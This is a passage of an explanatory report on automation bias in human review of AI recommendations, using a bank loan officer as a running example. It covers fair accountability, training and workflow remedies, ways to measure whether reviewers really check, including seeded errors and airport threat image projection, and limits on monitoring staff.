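In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, the social psychologist Nicolas Spatola (2026) describes a similar problem in government. He argues that officials can remain formally responsible while time pressure and productivity targets discourage them from questioning the AI. He reports that in his own research, people who came to rely on a system that gave direct answers became less able to detect even obvious errors. His article is an opinion piece about public agencies, but bank staff also work to targets.

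Threatening this reviewer cannot make her check more carefully, because she has nothing to check. She can reduce her risk only by pushing for more refusals, passing more cases to her superiors or finding another job. Punishing her for the café owner's loan also gives whoever decided what appears on her screen no new reason to change it.

### The case for a named person

People who favour personal accountability can accept all this and still want a named person to be responsible for every decision. If nobody has to answer for the loans, nobody has a strong reason to ask for more time, better data or the power to stop a bad loan. A head of lending who may have to explain several hundred unread files has good reason to find out how long a proper review takes. The New England bankers took fewer risks when their own wealth was at stake, which also suggests that personal liability can influence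 people who control how a bank operates.

Having to sign off on loans might benefit even a junior reviewer. She can tell her manager that she won't sign until she has seen the bank statements, which is a stronger argument than a general complaint about workload. But this works only if she can refuse without damaging her career.

Customers need a named person too. If the bank writes to tell the café owner that "our systems" turned him down, he has nobody to persuade. Someone with the power to reopen his file could look at his statements, explain the refusal and correct a mistake. That person doesn't have to be the one who first handled his application, and a more senior employee would usually be more useful.

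These are good reasons to name the person who can change how the work is done, and to give customers a contact who can change the decision. They don't justify punishing a reviewer for an error she had no way to find.

### When accountability is fair

Critics and defenders of personal accountability could probably agree on five conditions for holding a reviewer accountable. The table shows how they apply to the loan officer who signed the café owner's loan and to the junior reviewer.

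| Condition | Loan officer | Junior reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to override | She could refuse the loan herself | She needed her manager's permission |
| Time | A few minutes, enough to compare two income figures | Two minutes, too few for a full review |
| Information | The bank statements were in the file | She saw only the form and the recommendation |
| Competence | She knew how to assess affordability | She was still learning |
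| Protection for reasonable mistakes | Depends on how the bank treats honest errors | Depends on how the bank treats honest errors |

The loan officer had what she needed to catch the error, so the bank could fairly ask her why she didn't. The junior reviewer didn't have what she needed, so questions about her file should go to whoever set her time limit and withheld the statements.

The conditions depend on one another, since extra time helps only if people can see the data and interpret it. Information also includes clear rules. According to Simmons & Simmons' *Suspicious Activity Reports*, the Law Commission considered it unsatisfactory for people to face personal criminal liability under complicated legislation when the official guidance was scattered and sometimes contradictory.

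Protecting reviewers who make reasonable mistakes means judging them by what a careful person would have done with the same file at the time, much as legal tests of reasonable conduct do. The protection has to apply equally whether they accepted or overrode the AI's recommendation, or staff will learn which kind of mistake is safer for them. It would not cover a reviewer who falsely claimed to have read the statements in the file.

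Competence is the hardest condition to settle. When a system predicts defaults better than any of the bank's staff, arguably no reviewer can fairly answer for its predictions. The bank could still hold a reviewer accountable for checking facts, such as whether the income on the form matches the statements, and hold a manager accountable for the decision to trust the system's predictions.

Meeting these conditions costs money, mostly in staff time. A bank unwilling to pay could stop describing the junior reviewer's signature as a check, treat the decisions as automated and name the manager who chose to automate them. It would then have to give customers the rights that data protection law requires for automated decisions.

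## Which training and working methods reduce over-reliance?

The most promising training lets people experience a system's mistakes first-hand. In one experiment, a short explanation of automation bias also cut commission errors by about a third. The best-supported working methods make reviewers look at the evidence before they see the AI's answer, or make that evidence quicker to check. Having a second person watch the same screen did not help in the experiment that tested this directly. Most studies tested students or online volunteers within a few hours, so nobody knows how well these remedies would last in a bank.

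### Being told about errors and meeting them

A bank can tell new loan officers that its scoring system makes mistakes, or it can include some of those mistakes in their practice files. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey compared the two approaches by having 23 engineering students run a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm, named the fault and proposed a repair. The students could click on gauges to check whether the aid was right.

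The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. During training, one group saw the aid handle all ten faults correctly. For the other group, it gave no alarm for two of the ten, and the researchers made sure afterwards that the students knew this. In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80 per cent also missed the tenth fault, compared with 18 per cent of those who had experienced missed alarms in training.

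When the aid missed another fault later in the test, the two groups did about equally well (22 and 18 per cent overlooked it). By then the warned students had also experienced a missed alarm. So experiencing a miss seems to matter more than where it happens, but a bank would rather its staff experienced one in a practice file than on a real loan.

The benefit of this training did not extend to the aid's other kinds of mistake. At the end of the test the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74 per cent of the students followed it, with no real difference between the groups. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which students trained with wrong diagnoses instead. Those students checked diagnoses more carefully but were no more alert to missed alarms. A loan officer who has practised only on wrong "approve" recommendations may therefore still take the absence of a warning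 as proof that an applicant has no other loans, so her practice files should include missed warnings as well as wrong recommendations.

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) tested 88 engineering students on the same simulator. For half of them, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. For all of them, it then diagnosed either five or 20 faults correctly before giving a wrong diagnosis at the end. Two of the 44 students who had seen the early error followed the final wrong diagnosis (4.5 per cent), compared with nine of the 44 who had not (20 per cent). Only 11 students followed it in total, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

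The early failure affected checking for the whole session, which lasted up to two hours. The students' trust in the aid gradually recovered as it diagnosed more faults correctly, but they still opened 97 per cent of the gauges they needed, compared with 92 per cent in the other group. This is encouraging, because a bank can expect its officers to trust a good system more over time. But an officer may see thousands of sound recommendations between serious errors, and 20 correct diagnoses are a weak test of whether the effect would last that long.

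Some similar evidence comes from outside the laboratory. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) surveyed 380 law students, 79 per cent of whom had come across court cases invented by an AI, and found that students who had done so tended to check more. The experience may have made them more careful, or careful students may have been more likely to spot the fakes.

### Looking without seeing

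Manzey and colleagues also studied why people followed the wrong diagnosis. They stopped the simulation as soon as each student had decided, then asked the student what the gauges had shown.

Six of the 11 students who made the error had not opened all the gauges they needed. Four others had opened them all but could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of these four remembered a normal nitrogen flow, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, although the gauge had shown a much lower flow. Only one student followed the aid despite knowing that the evidence contradicted it, which Jovchevski and colleagues call strong automation bias.

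The numbers are tiny, but Manzey and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in their first experiment, where 11 of the 18 students who followed a wrong diagnosis had opened everything they needed to check it. Students who caught the error spent longer on the gauges that contradicted the aid, while those who missed it took no longer than usual.

This is a reason to have loan officers type in the income from the bank statements instead of only opening them, although nobody seems to have tested whether doing so reduces commission errors.

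### Explaining the bias

The second study in Skitka's NASA report tested several simple remedies. Its 144 students flew four simulated flights, some alone and some in pairs, with an aid that missed six events and gave six wrong instructions. Telling one group that they could verify the aid's instructions and another that they must made no significant difference.

A third group also had to verify, but Skitka told these students why. She said that people tend to rely too much on automated aids, described omission and commission errors, and explained how to avoid each. They followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for students with ordinary training and 3.31 for those who only had to verify. The explanation would add only a few minutes to a course, so it is worth including, although the students who heard it still followed 43 per cent of the wrong instructions.

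Half the students also saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction the aid gave, but it had no effect. A similar prompt in a bank, such as "please check this recommendation" above an "approve" button, may not work either.

None of these measures reduced omission errors. Students missed an average of 1.85 of the six events that the aid failed to announce, whatever their training. When an alert is missing, people have nothing to prompt a check, as they would with a wrong instruction. For omission errors, it may be safer to build the check into the task, so that the loan officer reads the credit report on every file whether or not the system shows a warning.

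*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a literature review that Manzey co-wrote, concludes that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". That is compatible with these experiments if "prevented" means eliminated, since training reduced the errors in several experiments but did not eliminate them in any.

### A second person

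Skitka's study compared 48 pairs of students with 48 people working alone, and the pairs made no fewer errors of either kind. In each pair, the pilot flew and pressed the buttons, while the co-pilot solved multiplication problems as a stand-in for a co-pilot's other duties. Both were responsible for watching the instruments.

A second reviewer ought to help a lot if the two people work independently. If each misses 31 per cent of the events that the aid doesn't announce, the average in this study, both would miss the same event only about 10 per cent of the time (0.31 × 0.31). The pairs did not come close to this improvement. Skitka had predicted that social loafing, the tendency to make less effort in a group than alone, might be one obstacle. She cites an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors in spotting brief flashes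 on a screen as people working alone.

The co-pilots' arithmetic may also have distracted them. But a second approver at a bank has other work too, and normally sees both the AI's recommendation and her colleague's approval. A fairer test of second approval would hide both from her until she had reached her own view. Reviewing files this way would double the staff time for each one, so a bank could probably do it only for large or unusual loans.

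### Courses in AI literacy

Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues tested a two-hour AI-literacy workshop at a French middle school (*Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, 2026). Pupils were taught why a language model can give fluent but wrong answers, and they practised judging its responses and improving their questions. Two days later, 76 pupils who had attended and 40 who had not each used a chatbot to solve six science problems.

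Each problem came with a suggested question for the pupils to ask the chatbot. Half of these questions left out important information and usually led to poor answers.

| | Attended the workshop | Did not attend |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a poor suggested question | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Accepted a good suggested question | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up after accepting a poor question | 59.2% | 27.9% |

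The workshop does not seem to have made pupils suspicious of everything, since the small difference on good questions could easily be due to chance. Pupils who attended were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct and scored modestly higher on the problems.

However, which classes attended the workshop depended on the school's timetable, so the groups may have differed from the start. Clerc and colleagues also left out 27 pupils who attended the workshop but missed the test. The workshop did not teach pupils to check facts against outside sources, which is most of what a loan officer needs to do. The study is better evidence for the kind of prompting course that Citi runs than for a course in reviewing credit files.

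People can also learn about AI without becoming better at resisting it. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants in a role-playing exercise about how language models learn scored higher on an AI literacy test than a control group (55.2 compared with 51.4). But they did not rate themselves significantly better at recognising when an AI was trying to persuade them. A bank that judged such a course only by the test score would miss this second result.

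The closest evidence about trained professionals comes from a randomised trial with doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a course, described in the protocol *Trust or Verify?*, on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. Each doctor then diagnosed six cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. The researchers gave half the doctors correct suggestions and planted errors in three of the six suggestions given to the other half. The newsletter AI-Rx reports average accuracy of 84.9 per cent with correct suggestions and 73.3 per cent with the planted errors.

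AI-Rx concludes that automation bias "isn't an education problem", but the trial cannot show this because it had no group of untrained doctors, who might have done much worse. Correct suggestions probably also raised the scores of the doctors who received them, so part of the gap may reflect the other doctors' lack of that help rather than harm from bad advice. The trial does suggest that a bank should not assume its trained staff will catch the system's errors.

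Knowing the subject may protect people more than knowing about AI does, but the protection is partial. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and online volunteers judged tutoring questions with an AI's suggested answers. When the AI was wrong, the tutors were wrong 66 per cent of the time and the volunteers 75.5 per cent.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Cognitive forcing functions are working methods that interrupt people's routine at the moment of decision and make them think. Buçinca and colleagues tested several in an experiment, including asking people to decide before they saw the AI's recommendation, making them wait for it, and letting them choose whether to see it at all. Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, report that these steps reduced over-reliance more than explanations of the AI's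 advice did. People gave the lowest ratings to the steps that worked best, so a bank that chose a design by asking its staff which they preferred could easily pick a less effective one.

Making a decision before seeing the AI's recommendation works against anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. A loan officer who has already used a café owner's bank statements to estimate his monthly income at £2,600 can check the AI's "approve" against her own figure. However, she must do some of the work the AI was supposed to save her.

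Deciding first also carries a risk. An officer who has committed herself to "refuse" might defend that answer even when "approve" is correct, like the people in Tetlock's 1989 experiment who took a position too early. She should therefore enter the facts before she records a provisional decision.

Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, show that people still accept wrong AI answers and reject correct ones when they decide before seeing the AI's answer. They recruited doctors and members of the public through Prolific and gave each person 30 questions. The doctors diagnosed patients from a list of symptoms, and the others answered science questions. Everyone chose an answer, saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and could then change their own. When the doctors trusted the AI highly, they accepted 26 per cent of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8 per cent when they trusted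 it less. When their trust was low, they rejected 68 per cent of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40 per cent otherwise.

The researchers then varied the AI's behaviour according to how much people said they trusted it. When trust was high, the AI gave reasons why its answer might be wrong, and when trust was low, it gave reasons in favour of its answer. In the best case, this reduced inappropriate reliance by 38 per cent and improved accuracy by 20 per cent. Forced pauses reduced over-reliance but not under-reliance.

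These are among the few good results that include professionals, although there were only 20 doctors in each group. A bank would find the method hard to copy. Participants learned the right answer after every question, whereas a loan officer may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays. Participants also had to report their trust each time, because the researchers could not estimate it accurately from behaviour alone.

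Forcing people to think seems to work less well when the AI writes text. Ashktorab and colleagues asked 34 people to answer customers' questions in writing from a reference document, with suggestions from a language model that sometimes invented facts. Steps such as working out an answer first improved the quality of the writing overall, but did not significantly reduce the damage from the invented facts. People often wrote a correct answer and then added the AI's text, even when the two conflicted. An officer writing a credit memo could likewise give the café owner's income correctly as £2,600, then add a sentence from the AI that gives it as £4,000.

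The same people also used more of the AI's text when they were not required to write first. Ashktorab and colleagues think these participants were making up for their earlier effort. If so, the requirement does not form a habit, and a bank would have to keep it permanently.

The wording of the step also matters. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) compared several of these functions in AI-assisted writing. People who had to examine the assumptions behind the AI's plan relied on its errors least, and people who had to consider "what if" questions relied on them most. The difference was statistically significant but small, and no other pair of methods clearly differed.

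### When explanations help

Banks often want AI to explain its recommendations so that staff can judge them, but people tend to find any reasonable explanation convincing. *Is That Clear?* (2026) summarises research in which explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong recommendations, but did not improve the results people and AI achieved together.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows how over-reliance can look like success. In this experiment, the AI was right 75 per cent of the time, and participants saw its advice in simpler or richer displays.

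| | Simpler display | Richer display |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was right | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Overrode the AI when it was wrong | 43.8% | 35.4% |

When these figures are weighted by the AI's accuracy, participants handled about 62 per cent of cases correctly with the simpler display and 67 per cent with the richer one. They did better with the richer display because they followed the AI more often and it was usually right, not because they had become better at telling good advice from bad. If they had behaved the same way with an AI that was right only half the time, they would have scored about 56 per cent with either display.

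*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites research in which explanations kept people from accepting wrong suggestions only when they made checking the AI easier or more worthwhile than trusting it. For example, an explanation such as "The applicant has a stable income that comfortably covers the repayments" gives a loan officer another claim to believe. "Monthly income £4,000, application form, page 2" shows her where the figure came from, so she may notice that it did not come from the bank.

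*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* reports that sources had a more balanced effect than explanations, because they helped people accept correct suggestions and discouraged them from accepting wrong ones. Staff still have to open the links to those sources, though. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) describes 22 professional analysts who checked AI-written data analyses. They began by asking what the tool had done, and waited until something seemed wrong before looking at whether the data made sense. A bank could therefore require officers to make one check against the data on every file, even when nothing seems wrong.

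Putting the conflicting evidence beside the recommendation may work even better. In another part of Skitka's report, 70 students imagined flying an aircraft whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed the other failing. Skitka told them how reliable each source was and varied the figures over 18 decisions. The students usually followed the more reliable source and showed no overall preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that people make commission errors mainly because they don't look at the other evidence. The emergency was imagined and both readings were spelled out, but the result suggests that an officer who saw "£4,000 on the form, £2,600 in the bank" beside the word "approve" would probably stop.

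### Showing uncertainty

An AI can also express uncertainty. *Is That Clear?* reports that people rely less on a language model that expresses doubt in the first person, with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but". *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* reports that the effect depends on the wording. These warnings are useful only if the AI expresses more doubt when it is wrong, and a scoring system that has accepted a false income figure has no basis for lowering its confidence.

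Telling people a system's general error rate is different from warning them about one case, and it can reassure them. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* found that, in a simulated search for underwater mines, people who knew the system's false-alarm rate trusted it more than people who did not. An officer who learns that a system is wrong in one file out of 20 may be reassured if they had expected more errors. The warning in the experiment by Kupfer and colleagues did increase checking, but it stressed that similar systems had made errors and gave no reassuring figure.

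Staff may also fail to notice when a system gets worse. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, people received immediate feedback on their own results, but their trust in an automated aid did not track changes in its reliability. So if monitoring shows that a bank's scoring system has become less accurate for sole traders, the bank should tell its officers which files are affected.

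### Limits on caseload and reviewing time

*From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* notes that automation bias and complacency tend to increase with workload. The review that Manzey co-wrote found that complacency appears when other tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. Both findings support giving loan officers fewer files and fewer interruptions. But nobody seems to have run trials of caseload limits, so a bank has no evidence for choosing between 40 files a day and 60.

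It is unclear how much it would help to limit how long someone reviews at a stretch. Leigh Coney argues, according to American Banker, that trying to stay alert to every output exhausts reviewers and leads to more mistakes. This is plausible, but the students in Manzey's experiment who had experienced an early failure checked almost everything for two hours, with short breaks. A credit officer might tire sooner, because the students had a varied task and knew they were in an experiment.

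Coney suggests rotating reviews among teams, appointing a different "AI skeptic" each week to look for missed errors, and occasionally bringing in outside experts. Patrick Hall recommends giving reviewers real ownership of the final decision so that the work feels important. Neither cites a trial of these ideas in a bank. One drawback of rotation is that a reviewer from the mortgage team may not know what a café's bank statements should look like.

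### Comparing the remedies

The costs in this table are rough estimates for a bank. The results come from the experiments.

| Remedy | Participants | Result | Time between training and test | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting wrong advice early | Engineering students | 4.5% followed a later error, against 20% | Up to two hours | Half a day per person |
| Explaining automation bias | Students | Followed 2.59 of 6 wrong instructions, against 3.84 | Same session | Under an hour per person |
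| AI-literacy workshop | Pupils aged 13 to 15 | Twice as many follow-up questions after poor prompts | Two days | Two hours per person |
| Reasons for and against, depending on trust | Doctors and the public | Up to 38% less inappropriate reliance | None, as it is part of the task | Under a minute per file |
| Second person | Students | No significant effect | Same session | Up to double the staff time |
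| Caseload limit | None | Unknown | Unknown | Fewer files per day |

Only the school workshop was tested on a later day, and only the fourth remedy was tested on professionals. The percentages also measure different things, so they cannot show that one remedy is several times better than another. A bank could reasonably start with the training, which is cheap and unlikely to do much harm, and then change the task, because people still followed many wrong instructions after automation bias was explained to them.

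### Redesigning the loan officer's task

The loan officer's training could take half a day. Her trainer would explain omission and commission errors, give her about 30 old files, several of which contain a wrong "approve" or lack a needed warning, and then show her each error she missed. Her daily work could then follow these steps. The minutes are invented for illustration and assume she now spends three minutes on a file.

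| Step | Reason for it | Added minutes |
|---|---|---|
| With the recommendation hidden, she enters the average monthly income from the bank statements | She has to take in the figure before she can be anchored | 1.5 |
| She enters existing loans from the credit report, with or without a warning | Neither an explanation of the bias nor a "Verify" prompt reduced omission errors in Skitka's study | 1 |
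| She records a provisional decision | She forms her own view after seeing the facts | 0.5 |
| The recommendation appears beside her figures and the system's, with links to the pages | She can see a conflict and check it quickly | 0.5 |
| She resolves any conflict before she can approve the loan | Otherwise two contradictory figures may stay in the file | 1.5 on average (15 minutes in one file in ten) |

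With the café owner's file, she would enter £2,600 and find his second loan before the word "approve" appeared. The screen would then show that the system had used £4,000.

The five extra minutes bring each file to eight, so she could complete 56 files in a seven-and-a-half-hour day instead of 150. If her time costs the bank £30 an hour, each file costs an extra £2.50. If a bad loan of this size loses the bank £10,000, the new steps cover their cost by preventing one bad loan in every 4,000 files. But they could also make her more reluctant to lend. If turning away a sound borrower costs £1,000 in lost profit, ten extra wrong refusals would cancel out the saving from one bad loan prevented.

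The bank would also have to lower her target. If it still expected 150 files a day, she would soon start copying the income from the application form, because that is quicker than finding the payments in six months of bank statements.

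## How can a firm tell whether its reviewers are really checking?

The surest way for a firm to tell whether its reviewers are really checking is to plant wrong AI recommendations among real files and count how many the reviewers catch. Override rates and reviewing times are easy to collect, but they can't separate good reviewers from bad ones. Experience in airport security suggests that planting errors may also keep people alert. However, a firm must plant many errors to get a reliable figure, and staff may learn to recognise them.

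### What a bank can count

Suppose the bank wants to know how well the loan officer and her colleagues review files. It could calculate six measures.

| Measure | Formula | Needs a known right answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Overrides ÷ recommendations reviewed | No |
| Time per case | Total reviewing time ÷ cases reviewed | No |
| Evidence opened | Required documents opened ÷ required documents in the files | No |
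| Detection rate | Wrong recommendations caught ÷ all wrong recommendations | Yes |
| Wrongful override rate | Right recommendations overridden ÷ all right recommendations | Yes |
| Agreement with a blind second review | Cases where both reviewers decide alike ÷ cases reviewed twice | No |

Records of how long a reviewer spent on a file and what evidence they opened are most useful at the extremes. An officer who approves a file eight seconds after opening it has not read six months of bank statements. But an officer who takes 12 minutes may have been on the phone, and many of the students in Manzey's experiments who followed a wrong diagnosis had opened every gauge they needed to check it.

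An officer who refused one file in ten at random would stop about a tenth of the wrong approvals. The bank should therefore count an error as caught only if the officer identifies it in her reason for refusing the file.

In a blind second review, a colleague decides the same case without seeing the AI's recommendation or the first decision. High agreement can be misleading, because most cases get the same decision anyway. Two officers who each approved 95 per cent of files at random would agree on about 90 per cent of them (0.95² + 0.05²). The disagreements are more useful. If a senior underwriter settles them, the bank gets a reasonable stand-in for the right answer in those cases. She should also check some cases where the first two reviewers agreed, since both may have missed the same thing.

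### Two reviewers with the same override rate

An invented example shows why the override rate misleads. Two reviewers each see 1,000 recommendations, of which 40 are wrong, and each overrides 20.

| | First reviewer | Second reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Errors corrected | 12 | 2 |
| Right answers spoiled | 8 | 18 |
| Detection rate | 30% | 5% |
| Wrongful override rate | 0.8% | 1.9% |
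| Errors left | 36 | 56 |

The errors left after review are the original 40, minus those the reviewer corrected, plus any right answers the reviewer changed to wrong ones. The second reviewer left the bank with more errors than the 40 it would have had with no review. A manager who saw only the override rate would think the two reviewers equally good. If he set a target override rate of 3 per cent, both could meet it by rejecting ten more files at random, and nearly all of those files would be sound.

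Counting errors treats them as equally costly. Suppose every wrong recommendation was to make a bad loan that would lose £10,000, and each sound borrower turned away costs £1,000 in profit, as in the earlier example of the redesigned task. The second reviewer saves £20,000 and loses £18,000, a gain of £2,000 before the bank pays for her time. The first reviewer gains £112,000. The bank therefore needs to count bad loans approved and sound borrowers turned away separately.

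Reviewers can also achieve a high detection rate by rejecting too much. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) asked 801 untrained volunteers to judge whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. Commercial face recognition systems would wrongly match the different-person pairs. Even on the hardest of these, volunteers avoided the system's mistake about 79 per cent of the time, but they failed to recognise a third of the genuine matches.

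If reviewers made errors at the same rates as the volunteers when checking 1,000 matches, 40 of them false, they would catch about 32 false matches and reject about 317 true ones. The real result would probably be less extreme, because the researchers chose difficult true matches and showed three times as many false ones, which may have encouraged volunteers to answer "different".

### Separating ignorance from deference

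A missed error can mean that the reviewer did not know better, or that she did and gave way to the AI. Researchers can separate the two by recording her decision before she sees the AI's advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, by von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), uses two measures of this kind:

- Relative self-reliance = right first decisions kept ÷ cases where the first decision was right and the AI was wrong
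- Relative AI reliance = wrong first decisions corrected ÷ cases where the first decision was wrong and the AI was right

Both would be 100 per cent for a perfect reviewer, and both require a known right answer.

For example, suppose the AI is wrong on 50 test files. The officer's first decision is right on 40 of them, but she keeps it on only 30, so her relative self-reliance is 75 per cent. If she also misses the ten she got wrong at first, her detection rate is 60 per cent. She needs better knowledge of lending to catch those ten errors, and more resistance to the AI to catch the ten where she gave up a correct decision. Her bank could not tell from the detection rate alone which training to buy.

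Von Felten and colleagues point out that when a reviewer's first decision matches the AI's advice, nobody can tell whether the reviewer relied on the AI. A bank that shows the AI's recommendation at the start cannot calculate either measure. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 asked people to decide before seeing the AI's advice, at least in part. The provisional decision in the redesigned loan task would give a bank the same information.

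Text is harder to score than a decision. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, note that a language model's output can be partly correct or a matter of opinion. A bank can still test whether staff catch factual errors in a credit memo on a café by scoring individual statements instead of whole memos. There is no agreed answer to whether the memo is too optimistic about cafés in general, so the bank would need several experienced lenders to judge that.

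### Planting an error and removing it

A seeded error is a wrong AI output that the firm deliberately places among real cases. According to American Banker, the consultant Leigh Coney recommends seeding errors periodically and sharing the results anonymously with the whole team. The safest test file is an old one with the names and account numbers changed. A copy of the café owner's file, with its two income figures and its "approve", would test for commission errors, and a file with a second loan and no warning would test for omission errors.

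A bank could run the test in five steps:

1. Someone outside the lending team prepares the file, records the error in a separate register and gives the file an ordinary reference number.
2. The system adds it to an officer's queue at a random time.
3. Once she decides, the system stops the file before it can pay out money, send a letter or leave a search on anyone's credit record.
4. The system tells her that the file was a test and shows her the error, whether or not she caught it.
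5. The bank takes the file out of its lending figures and the data it uses to retrain the AI, then checks that it has removed as many seeded files as it put in.

Changing the recommendation on a live customer's file is riskier, because if the reviewer misses the test and the third step fails, the firm makes a bad loan. Anti-money-laundering teams need a similar safeguard, or an analyst might report an invented customer to the authorities.

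The Houston Forensic Science Center, a crime laboratory, submits mock cases to its own analysts. Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019), in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*, explain that the laboratory first studied how evidence normally reached each section, so that the mock cases would look real. The mock cases let the laboratory test its whole quality system as well as its analysts.

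A bank could also plant errors in work before it goes through automated checks. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes a test like this for companies that develop AI, where software monitors other AI systems and passes suspicious activity to people. The test would measure the share of planted flaws that both the software and the reviewers miss. If a bank's software stopped 60 per cent of planted errors and its officers caught half of the rest, 20 per cent would get through. According to the paper, nobody has yet run, or at least published, a comparable test of the people who review the flagged activity.

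### What airport screening found

Many airports insert stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into the X-rays of passengers' bags, then tell the screener whether she found the threat. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, report that screeners at one European airport caught 88 per cent of these images. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who fall below a minimum score to retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

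People overlook things they rarely find, which is a problem for both security screeners and loan reviewers. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes research in which people found a smaller share of the targets when 2 per cent of images contained one than when 50 per cent did. They were also quicker to decide that nothing was there.

Planting extra targets can make people less likely to miss rare ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 32 students search screens of letters for a T or an O, each of which appeared in one search in ten. Without planted targets, the students found 68.0 per cent of the targets. When the researchers mixed 50 planted targets into 150 real searches and gave feedback on the planted ones, students found 75.6 per cent of the real targets, with no significant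 rise in false alarms. A further experiment suggested that planted targets helped by making targets seem more common, and that feedback alone did not explain the benefit.

The benefit was limited to the kinds of target that the researchers planted. In another experiment, some students saw only one of the two letters in the planted searches, and they got no better at detecting the other. A bank that planted only false incomes might therefore make its officers no better at noticing undeclared loans.

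Finding a letter is much simpler than reading a credit file. The researchers also planted one target for every three real searches. At that rate, a bank would add about 333 test files to every 1,000 real ones, and reviewing them at three minutes each would take nearly 17 hours. Nobody knows whether ten test files would keep loan officers alert. *A Reference Architecture for Plausible Threat Image Projection* (2020) cites studies in which planted threats improved airport screeners' vigilance, so the effect is not limited to students, but screeners, like the students, search images rather than weigh documents.

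### How many seeded errors are enough

A detection rate from a handful of tests is mostly luck. The usual formula for the number needed is:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ E²

Here p is the expected detection rate, E is the acceptable margin of error, and 1.96 corresponds to 95 per cent confidence. For a rate near 50 per cent and a margin of ten percentage points, n is 3.84 × 0.25 ÷ 0.01, or about 96. For a margin of five points, n is about 384.

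If an officer receives two seeded files a week, the bank needs nearly a year to collect 96 results. After five weeks, it would have ten results and a margin of error of about 31 points, far too wide to decide her bonus. Twelve officers with eight tests each would also give 96 results, enough for a rough team figure, though the team needs somewhat more because results from the same person tend to be alike. If the bank compared two such figures to judge whether a training course worked, the difference would have a margin of error of about 14 points.

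Finding 96 real errors would take far more work. The bank would have to recheck about 2,400 files if 4 per cent of recommendations are wrong, and about 9,600 files if 1 per cent are wrong.

### Unrealistic tests and gaming

Seeded errors measure real performance only if they resemble the mistakes the AI actually makes. In the face recognition study, volunteers wrongly accepted 8.5 per cent of the false matches a system makes at a looser security setting, but 21 per cent of those that remain at a stricter one. Stricter settings produce fewer errors, but they are harder to spot. Results also differed between systems of similar accuracy. A bank that buys a more accurate system should therefore replace its old test files, or it will overestimate how well its officers catch the new system's errors. The volunteers did not see the system's decision, and might have missed more errors if they had.

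Tests can also look fake. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 planted images, and the screeners judged about a third of them unrealistic. Some showed a gun passing through the heel of a shoe, or lying on top of a small purse where no terrorist would hide it. The problem affected 65 per cent of images of loose items in trays but only 8 per cent of images of bags. A loan officer might likewise notice that test applicants never telephone, or that their bank statements are a year out of date.

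People who recognise a test may work harder on it than usual. *Blind testing in firearms* says that when forensic analysts know they are taking a proficiency test, the results may overstate their accuracy in routine work. Officers could also warn one another about a test file, or reject anything that looks odd. The bank can vary the errors, use each file once per team and include test files with correct recommendations, on which officers who reject anything odd would score badly. It could tell staff that tests occur without saying when.

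Other measures are even easier to game. An officer judged on time can leave a file open without reading it, and one judged on documents opened can click through them all. An officer whose pay depends on a rate has a strong reason to learn how the bank calculates it.

### Limits on monitoring staff

Recording every click also intrudes on staff. British data protection law requires employers to have a lawful reason for monitoring, to tell workers what they record and why, and to collect no more than they need. Consent is rarely a good basis, because employees can hardly refuse their employer. German firms that have a works council must give it a say over software that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The EU's AI Act classes AI that evaluates workers' performance as high-risk, so a bank that used AI to score its reviewers could take on more legal duties.

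These rules allow seeded errors, which can be less intrusive than constant recording because the bank need only keep each test's result. Webcams and keystroke logs would be much harder to justify. Becker and colleagues cite an experiment in which filming people improved their detection overall but did not reduce the extra misses that occur when targets are rare.

Employment law affects how the bank uses the results. A dyslexic officer may need longer for each file, and a British employer must make reasonable adjustments for disabled staff, so ranking officers by speed could be discriminatory. The rules on automated decisions protect employees as well as borrowers. If software listed reviewers for dismissal because of low scores and a manager merely signed the list, the reviewers could argue that no human had meaningfully decided to dismiss them.

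### Asking about the process

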